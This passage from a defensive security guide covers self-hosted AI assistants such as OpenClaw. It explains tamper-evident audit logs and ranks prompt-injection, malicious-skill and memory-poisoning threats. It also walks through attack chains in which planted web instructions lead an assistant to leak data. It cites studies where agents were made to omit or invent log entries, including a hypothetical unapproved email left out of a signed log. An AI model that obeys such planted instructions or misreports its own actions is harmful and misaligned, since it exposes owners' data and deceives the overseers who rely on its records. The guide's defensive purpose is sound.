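Projects differ in how openly they describe this limit. OpenFang's *Merkle Hash-Chain Audit Trail* states that nobody can modify past events without detection and that the log needs no trusted third party. This holds only if an intruder who edits an entry cannot recalculate the rest of the chain. Sasana's more careful documentation grades an intact chain without an outside seal as "non-authoritative" evidence because the chain cannot reveal a complete rewrite. Signatures don't raise the grade if the key that verifies them is in the log, since an intruder can sign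 a new log with a new key.

### Checkpoints and copies held elsewhere

A checkpoint is a note of the latest hash and the number of entries, kept where the intruder cannot change it. In the example, the owner would save "4 entries, c8d4" on another device. A complete rewrite of the log would end in 2b91 instead of c8d4, and a shortened log would have fewer than 4 entries.

A checkpoint protects only the log entries made before it. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a defence for robots controlled by language models, notes that the interval between checkpoints determines how much recent history an attacker could remove without immediate detection. If an assistant makes 200 entries a day and saves a checkpoint each midnight, an intruder at 11 p.m. could rewrite most of that day's entries. *AuthGuard-R* suggests a checkpoint after every privileged action for high-risk uses. For a personal assistant, that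 would mean a checkpoint after each payment, new device pairing or change to openclaw.json.

The checkpoints must go somewhere that lets the sender add new ones but not replace old ones. *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorisation system for AI agents, suggests cloud storage that blocks deletion or a public transparency log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) uses a blockchain. An ordinary owner probably doesn't need a blockchain, since a second computer under separate control can do the same job.

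How separate the second place must be depends on whom the owner needs to convince. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a log in the operator's own domain requires others to trust the operator. An owner who only wants to know what the assistant did can keep the log on a spare laptop. An owner in dispute with a client over a deleted contract would need a record that neither the assistant nor the owner could have altered.

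A checkpoint can show that something changed, but restoring the original text requires a full copy. MITRE recommends forwarding events automatically to another machine with as little delay as possible. OpenClaw can export log records through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for sending such data. The operator should check that the export includes what an investigation would need, such as tool arguments, because forwarding doesn't add details missing from the log.

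### Keys that change over time

Between checkpoints, a secret key that changes with each entry can protect older entries. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes such a method. An attacker cannot read entries made before the break-in, and cannot modify or destroy them without detection.

The part that protects against alteration works roughly as follows. The logging machine and a trusted second machine start with the same secret key, k_1. For each entry, the logging machine uses the current key to calculate an authentication tag, a code that nobody can produce without that key. It then derives the next key and erases the old one:

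```
t_i     = MAC(k_i, h_i)
k_(i+1) = H(k_i)
```

A MAC function uses each log entry's key to produce that entry's tag. Each key is easy to compute from the previous one, but computing an earlier key from a later one is not feasible. An intruder who arrives after entry 500 finds k_501 and can forge entries from then on, but cannot recover k_300 to forge a new tag for entry 300. A second machine keeps k_1, so it can derive every key and check every tag.

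The intruder could still cut the log back to entry 300, but could not continue it from there without k_301, which no longer exists on the machine. The log would stop, and the second machine can detect this if entries are due at regular intervals.

This method is weak on a self-hosted assistant if the assistant's tools share an account with the logging program. An attacker who compromises the assistant can then immediately reach the current key, which makes every later entry suspect. Bernstein's *HMAC-chained audit log*, the guide to a smaller agent project, tells operators to keep its key off the disk volume that holds the log. A separate account for the logging program would help more, because an unsandboxed assistant can often read other volumes.

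Crosby and Wallach (2009) point out in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that nobody knows in advance when a logging machine will become untrustworthy. They therefore rely on outside auditors who regularly challenge the machine to prove that particular entries are still present and that the current log is consistent with the version the auditors saw before.

### Merkle trees and short proofs

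Checking a hash chain from the start means recalculating every hash. A Merkle tree makes it possible to check one entry with far fewer. The program hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. For four entries:

```
left  = H( H(entry_1) || H(entry_2) )
right = H( H(entry_3) || H(entry_4) )
root  = H( left || right )
```

An auditor with a trusted copy of the root can check entry 2 using only the entry itself, the hash of entry 1, and the value called "right". The auditor calculates the root from these and compares it with the trusted copy. Checking one entry in a log of four takes two extra hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. For a log of a million entries, it takes about 20, because 2^20 is 1,048,576.

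Crosby and Wallach use a version called a history tree, which can also prove that the log has only grown since an earlier root. Their prototype handled more than 1,750 events per second, so speed is unlikely to be a problem for one person's assistant. OpenFang uses the word "Merkle" for its log, but its documentation describes checking the whole chain in a single pass, so it may not support these short proofs.

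Privacy is a better reason than speed for a household to choose a tree. At 1,000 entries a day, an assistant would take almost three years to reach a million, and a modern computer can check a chain of that length quickly. With a tree, an owner disputing a single payment can show the bank that entry and about 20 hashes without handing over the rest of the log.

### Actions that never reach the log

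None of these methods can reveal an action that the program never recorded. Zhao proves this with two hypothetical histories. In one, the agent sends two approved emails. In the other, it also sends a third without approval and leaves it out of its log. Both histories produce the same log, with the same signatures, hash chains and checkpoints, so no rule based only on the log can tell which one happened. *Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly excludes completeness from its goals because it can protect only the events that reach it.

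Dai and colleagues tested this on the coding agent aider. They added a hash chain to aider's own record and made it write false entries in 28 runs, omitting a reply in half of them and inventing a sentence in the rest. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs, but a separate record that aider could not write to exposed the false entries every time. They also examined 16 agent frameworks, not including OpenClaw, and found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the program that wrote it.

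For their separate record, a program between the agent and the model saved every request and reply, and a monitor on the machine recorded which processes started and which files changed. Checking this record and the agent's own account against each other showed what the agent had left out and what it had invented. With all the rules fixed in advance, this method found 64 of 66 alterations. It reported no invented content in 84 unaltered records, and the omissions it reported were real gaps in what SWE-agent had recorded.

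These are strong results, but the tests covered only coding tasks of at most seven minutes. A personal assistant runs for months across several channels, so the rules may need adjusting. In an earlier test, the rules chosen in advance wrongly flagged 37 of 115 clean records, mostly because of one harmless feature of how the runs ended.

Asking another model to read the log is much less effective. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the clean ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the clean ones. Human readers, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the clean ones.

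In these tests, the program that keeps the record was compromised. An ordinary prompt injection changes only the model's decisions and leaves OpenClaw's code unaltered. The gateway will normally record the harmful tool call, so the main task is to keep the assistant's tools away from the record afterwards. A second source of records is essential if an attacker has altered the program or switched off its logging, or if a skill's script acts without going through the gateway's tools.

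Owners already have some other records to check the assistant's log against. A bank statement lists payments whether or not the assistant logged them, and a mail provider keeps sent messages, although an assistant with full mailbox access could delete those. If the model is remote, its provider may also have a copy of the traffic. Dai and colleagues retrieved records of 708 model calls from one provider, and every one matched their own record exactly.

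The comparison works best if the assistant has its own accounts. In one of Zhao's examples, a company's mail server shows four emails while the agent's signed log shows three. The company can't tell whether the agent sent the fourth, because a person could have used the same account.

### What the standards require

*Protection of Audit Information* is control AU-9 in SP 800-53, the security catalogue of the US standards institute NIST. It requires organisations to protect logs and logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion, and to alert someone when any of these happens. It counts log settings as audit information. For OpenClaw, that includes openclaw.json, which sets the log file's location and level of detail. According to Open Security Architecture, one optional enhancement is hardware that can write each record only once.

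NIST's AU-10, *Non-repudiation*, is more demanding than AU-9 because it requires irrefutable evidence that a person, or a process acting for that person, took a particular action. NIST includes AU-9 in its baselines for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, but AU-10 only in the high-impact one. A household can reasonably aim for AU-9 throughout and reserve something like AU-10 for payments and other actions it might have to prove to others. For those, the log should show the owner's separate approval of the exact action, since a "yes" in the chat window is not enough.

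Rules specific to AI are less settled. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to support automatic logging throughout their lifetime. The duty applies from December 2027 for a list of high-risk uses and from August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Most personal assistants will probably fall outside it, but one used to screen job applicants might not. Zhao notes that the Act does not specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent. The international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was still a final draft in September 2026.

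A draft from the IETF, the internet standards body, on identity for AI agents requires tamper-evident records. The minimum fields include the action requested but not details such as the recipient of an email. An assistant could therefore meet that minimum and still leave its owner unable to tell where a document went.

### Privacy against completeness

A more complete log does more harm if it leaks. A record of everything the model read would include medical letters, passwords pasted into a chat, and messages from people who never agreed to be logged. Sending a full copy to another machine creates a second place it can leak from.

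OpenClaw masks recognisable secrets before it writes them to the log file or transcript. For values of 18 characters or more, it keeps the first six and last four, which is usually enough to identify a leaked key without exposing it. The masking relies on patterns for data such as access keys and card numbers, so it won't mask private details like a diagnosis or a family argument.

A hash chain cannot distinguish an owner's deletion of old entries for privacy from an intruder's deletion. *aiAuthZ* solves this by encrypting sensitive content and including only its hash in the chain. When the retention period ends, the program erases the content, keeps the row and adds an entry recording the erasure. The chain remains valid, and the owner can still see that an action took place and how the system decided on it.

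A hash alone does not hide short or predictable content. Someone who has the hash of a four-digit PIN can hash all 10,000 possible PINs and look for a match. Adding a secret random value to the content before hashing prevents this, as long as the program erases the random value along with the content.

The retention period should be longer than the time it usually takes to notice a problem. In the backup example above, the false line went unnoticed for 17 days, so a log that kept its full contents for a week would no longer have shown which email the line came from. Ninety days of encrypted content and a year of bare entries would be a reasonable starting point, though none of these studies tested retention periods. For the second record, Zhao advises keeping only the fields a later check would need.

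### An arrangement for one owner

A second device, such as an old laptop, can hold the protected copy of the log. The assistant's machine needs a login on that device that can add entries but cannot read, change or delete them. It should send a short entry as soon as each tool finishes, with the important arguments and a hash of the full content. The full content can stay encrypted on the assistant's machine. The owner should be able to read the copy without going through the assistant, since a compromised assistant could leave entries out of its answer.

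To help detect suppressed recording, the first machine can send a signal every ten minutes, and the second can alert the owner if the signals stop. MITRE likewise recommends checking regularly that monitoring tools are still reporting, and restarting log forwarding automatically. A computer that sleeps overnight will also stop sending signals, so the owner should configure the second machine to allow for those gaps. Once a month, the owner can compare the copy with bank statements and sent mail.

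The owner should test the arrangement before relying on it. Changing a line in a spare copy of the log or removing its last few entries should produce a mismatch. Stopping the sender for an hour should produce an alert. The owner should also ask the assistant to delete a dummy entry from the second device, and confirm that the device blocks the deletion when the assistant attempts it.

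## Deciding which threats to fix first

Few owners will set up every defence at once, so a threat model has to prioritise the work. The usual method is to rate each threat's likelihood and potential harm, combine the two ratings into a risk level, and start with the threats that have the highest risk.

### OpenClaw's published ranking

The threat model for OpenClaw describes 22 threats, and OpenClaw ranks 13 of them by priority. P0 is for immediate work, P1 for short-term work and P2 for medium-term work.

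| Priority | Threat | Likelihood | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | Direct prompt injection (T-EXEC-001) | High | Critical | Critical |
| P0 | Malicious skill (T-PERSIST-001) | High | Critical | Critical |
| P0 | Credential harvesting by a skill (T-EXFIL-003) | Medium | Critical | Critical |
| P1 | Unauthorised commands (T-IMPACT-001) | Medium | Critical | High |
| P1 | Indirect prompt injection (T-EXEC-002) | High | High | High |
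| P1 | Bypass of command approvals (T-EXEC-004) | Medium | High | High |
| P1 | Token theft (T-ACCESS-003) | Medium | High | High |
| P1 | Data theft through web requests (T-EXFIL-001) | Medium | High | High |
| P1 | Exhausting credits or computing power (T-IMPACT-002) | High | Medium | High |
| P2 | Evading the marketplace's checks (T-EVADE-001) | High | Medium | Medium |
| P2 | Intercepting a pairing code (T-ACCESS-001) | Low | High | Medium |
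| P2 | Posing as an allowed sender (T-ACCESS-002) | Low | High | Medium |
| P2 | Malicious skill update (T-PERSIST-002) | Low | High | Medium |

OpenClaw sometimes gives threats with the same ratings different priorities. Credential harvesting and unauthorised commands are both rated medium likelihood and critical impact, but one is P0 and the other P1. Exhausting credits and evading the marketplace's checks also have identical ratings but are in different priority groups. OpenClaw gives no reason for either difference.

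The ranking also seems not to have been updated as the defences improved. OpenClaw's *MITRE ATLAS framework* (2026), the February version of the threat model, rated the remaining risk from malicious skills as critical. OpenClaw's *Persistence (AML.TA0006)* now rates it as high because the marketplace has added several kinds of scanning. All 13 rows of the ranking are the same as in February.

An owner shouldn't copy the order in any case, because it covers a whole platform and its marketplace. A bot that answers only its owner gets few direct messages from strangers but may read outside email every day, so indirect injection belongs above direct injection. The developers' immediate fixes are a sandbox for skills and checks on the output of sensitive actions. Both require changes to the program, and until those changes arrive, an owner's main option is to install fewer skills.

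OpenClaw also describes three attack chains, in which each threat prepares the next:

1. An attacker publishes a malicious skill, gets it past the marketplace's checks and harvests credentials.
2. An attacker injects a prompt, bypasses the command approvals and runs commands on the machine.
3. An attacker plants instructions in web content, the assistant fetches and follows them, and data leaves the machine.

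The attack chains are a better guide to what to fix first than the priority ratings. Evading the marketplace's checks is only P2, but it is the middle step between two P0 threats. OpenClaw's summary of recommendations has no item for unauthorised commands, but its plan to improve command approvals would interrupt the chain that leads to them.

### Settings, memory and logs in the ranking

Privilege escalation is well represented in the table, for example by token theft and approval bypass. None of the 22 entries in the February version deals with the persona files, the memory store or the logs, so identity corruption, memory poisoning and audit log tampering have no row. Log tampering would fit best under defence evasion, but the two entries in OpenClaw's *Defense evasion (AML.TA0007)* concern disguised skills and text that escapes the markers around outside content.

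OpenClaw lists tampering with the assistant's configuration as T-PERSIST-003 but leaves it out of the ranking. The entry recommends integrity checks and a log of configuration changes, but the summary of recommendations includes only the integrity checks, as a P2 item. OpenClaw rates the remaining risk as medium because the attack "requires local access".

That reasoning is weak for an assistant that already has local access. OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* describes a flaw that let a misled model save unsafe settings. The developers have fixed it, but an assistant without a sandbox may still reach the settings file with its ordinary tools.

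MITRE came to a different view of configuration tampering by counting techniques across its four OpenClaw cases. It listed configuration changes, prompt injection and tool misuse among the common techniques, and used an attack's maturity as a proxy for its likelihood. It also looked for "chokepoint techniques", the steps attackers rely on, and choosing a first repair that way is sensible too. Four cases from ten days are a small sample, but an owner still has good reason to move configuration tampering into the first group, especially as a household assistant seldom needs to change its own settings.

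### How one threat leads to another

Rating flaws separately can hide the most serious attack. In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) studied 470 OpenClaw advisories and found three flaws, each rated moderate or high, that together let an attacker run code on the host without logging in. They argue that fixing one layer at a time tends to miss such combinations. OWASP describes a similar case with no software flaw, in which an agent chains several tools and gets around restrictions that each tool enforces correctly.

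The four threats to a self-hosted assistant depend on one another in a similar way.

| Threat | What it can lead to |
|---|---|
| Privilege escalation | Changes to identity files, memory and logs together, because one account usually owns them all |
| Identity corruption | Misuse of admin functions under an altered rule, or false memories under a new rule about what to save |
| Memory poisoning | Misuse of admin functions on the strength of a false entry, and sometimes changes to the identity files |
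| Audit log tampering | No new access, but more time before anyone notices the other threats, and a harder repair |

Suppose a false line in MEMORY.md names a stranger as the person who looks after the family's computer. Weeks later, the stranger asks the assistant to pair a new phone with full permissions, and the assistant agrees. The stranger can now rewrite AGENTS.md and delete the log entry for the pairing. An assessor who scored the false line only by the bad answers it might cause would have ranked it near the bottom of the threats to fix.

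Lasting footholds of this kind are common in published attacks on AI applications. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) divides attacks that begin with a prompt into seven stages and applies them to 36 prominent incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. One stage is persistence, meaning that the malicious instructions survive beyond a single run of the model. Seventeen of the 36 cases included it: none of the three from 2023, five of the 12 from 2024, and 12 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026. The paper gives both five and six for 2024, but its list of incidents supports five.

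Only six of these 17 cases are memory poisoning in the sense used here. They used what the paper calls retrieval-independent persistence, in which the instructions come back in every later conversation, much as MEMORY.md does in OpenClaw's main private session. In nine others, the instructions sat in an email, document or invitation until the application happened to retrieve it. Of the remaining two, one relied on a code repository and the other lasted only for a single session.

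The paper is less useful for ranking the other threats. Its "privilege escalation" stage refers to jailbreaking, which is getting a model to do something it was trained to refuse, so the counts for that stage don't measure how often attackers reach admin functions. It has no separate stage for log tampering. Brodt and colleagues also chose well-known cases, so the share of those attacks that persisted is not the chance that an attack on a particular household will persist.

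Its account of how the stages depend on each other is more helpful. An attacker can keep sending new orders to a compromised assistant only if their original instructions persist and the assistant fetches material from the internet, as in the HEARTBEAT.md attack described earlier. Preventing lasting changes therefore also removes the attacker's remote control, although a single injected prompt can still do immediate damage.

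### Scoring an attack that needs several steps

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) shows how to score linked steps. It models a developer who runs a small booking business with OpenClaw, and rates likelihood and impact as low, moderate or high. If those ratings count as 1, 2 and 3, the risk is likelihood multiplied by impact, from 1 to 9.

In one scenario, a malicious customer emails the business to steal other customers' records. The email has to mislead the model, and the data has to leave the machine. For each requirement, the researchers assume that the attacker takes the easiest route. The harder requirement then sets the likelihood (L) of the whole attack:

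```
L = min( max(routes that mislead the model), max(routes that send data out) )
```

Without a sandbox, the risk was 9. A sandbox with no network access blocked one route, but the assistant could still send the records by email or put them in a link in its reply, so the risk remained 9. It fell to 3 only when the researchers added a list of permitted email recipients and a filter for links. Blocking only one of several easy routes may therefore not reduce the risk.

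The study rates the impact of poisoned memory as moderate and weakened security settings as high, and it includes no scenario for log tampering. The moderate rating is fair for a false memory that stays in the memory file, but too low for one that can lead the assistant to weaken its security settings.

### An invented household

The household and scores in this example are illustrative. A family runs an assistant on a shared computer without a sandbox. It reads the family inbox, pays bills of up to £200 a day and can unlock the front door. The parents, two teenagers and a dog walker can message it in a group chat. It sends a copy of its log to an old laptop, where it can add entries but cannot change existing ones.

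The family uses the scale from Van hamme and colleagues, in which impact depends partly on recovery. Low means a quick recovery, moderate means one that takes effort, and high means one that is prolonged or perhaps impossible. The family then adds two defences:

- A separate administrator account locks the identity files and settings.
- A separate screen asks a parent to approve commands, payments and requests to unlock the door.

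Each cell gives likelihood times impact.

| Threat | No defences, log copied to the laptop | Both defences, log copied to the laptop | Both defences, log only in the assistant's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege escalation | 3 × 3 = 9 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Identity corruption | 2 × 3 = 6 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 1 × 2 = 2 |
| Memory poisoning | 3 × 2 = 6 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| Audit log tampering | 3 × 1 = 3 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 3 × 2 = 6 |

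The lock makes identity corruption unlikely. It also protects the approval rule, which an attacker could otherwise get the assistant to switch off. The approval screen doesn't keep false memories out, so their likelihood stays at 3, but a parent would probably notice an unfamiliar payee. Privilege escalation falls only to 4 because a busy parent may approve a bad command and the assistant can still read the family's private documents.

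Log tampering remains likely throughout because the assistant has to edit files without approval to save memories, and the same tools can reach the local log. Tampering does little harm as long as the laptop holds a second copy of the log. The family would next address privilege escalation, perhaps by putting the assistant in a sandbox.

If the only log belongs to the assistant's account, the order changes. An intruder can erase the record of which documents the assistant opened and which email a false memory came from, so recovery takes longer for both threats. Three threats now tie at 6. Their dependencies break the tie, because copying the log to the laptop brings all three back down to 4, 3 and 3. A sandbox might also lower more than one score, but the family would lose some of the assistant's abilities. The log copy should come first, even though log tampering had the lowest score when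 the family began.

### Objections to the scores

Two careful people could score this household differently, and nobody has measured the likelihoods. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge their ratings rest on expert judgement. They also warn their formula can underestimate the risk when several moderate routes interact.

Risk scores can look more precise than the ratings behind them. The numbers only stand for words, so a risk of 6 is not twice a risk of 3. Multiplication also gives a frequent nuisance and a rare disaster the same score of 3. A family would be right to worry more about a small chance of a burglary than about an assistant that often recommends the wrong brand of tea, even if both score 3.

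Written scores at least let someone else find the assumption that the decision depends on. Van hamme and colleagues use a coarse scale and record a rating for every step, so a critic can dispute one step without rejecting the whole analysis. In the household example, if a critic rated memory poisoning as only moderately likely, its score in the last column would fall from 6 to 4. Copying the log would still lower three scores, so the decision would not change.

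Privilege escalation would come first again if the family could trace an intrusion just as well without the log, because the scores in the last column would then match those in the middle one. The scores are rough, but the family can test whether the log makes a difference by choosing a line in MEMORY.md from a few weeks ago and trying to find its source without opening the log.

### The order of repair after a suspected compromise

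The same dependencies determine the order of cleanup. A repair comes too early if the attacker can undo it through something the owner has not yet fixed. For example, an owner who corrects MEMORY.md while the attacker still holds the gateway's token may have to correct it again the next day.

OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* recommends containing the problem, replacing credentials, auditing and then collecting evidence. Its instructions for the first two stages are sound. However, it has the operator read logs and transcripts on the machine that may be compromised, and it has no step for the identity files or memory. A fuller order for a household would be:

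1. Isolate the assistant. Stop the gateway and disconnect the computer from the network. Before any restart, OpenClaw advises limiting the gateway to connections from the same machine and closing risky chats.
2. Preserve the outside log. Withdraw the computer's login to the laptop so that it cannot add false entries, and make a copy. Keep the local logs and transcripts too, since any differences may show what the attacker wanted to hide.
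3. Revoke access from another device. Replace the gateway's token or password, the secrets on remote devices, and the keys for chat services, the model provider and other connected accounts. Disconnecting the computer does not stop someone from using a stolen key elsewhere.
4. Restore the settings, then the identity files. OpenClaw suggests checking for changes to network exposure, authentication, chat policies, elevated tools and plugins. The identity files should be clean before the assistant handles its memory again, because a corrupted rule in AGENTS.md could lead it to save the same falsehood.
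5. Review memory against the outside log, which can help to date the false entry and identify the later entries that depend on it.
6. Reconnect one service at a time. Run `openclaw security audit --deep` first, start with something harmless such as reading the calendar, and leave payments and the front door until last.

If the attacker ran commands outside a sandbox, the owner should reinstall the operating system before the fourth step, because the attacker may have altered other programs on the computer. If money is leaving the account, the owner should call the bank before doing anything else.
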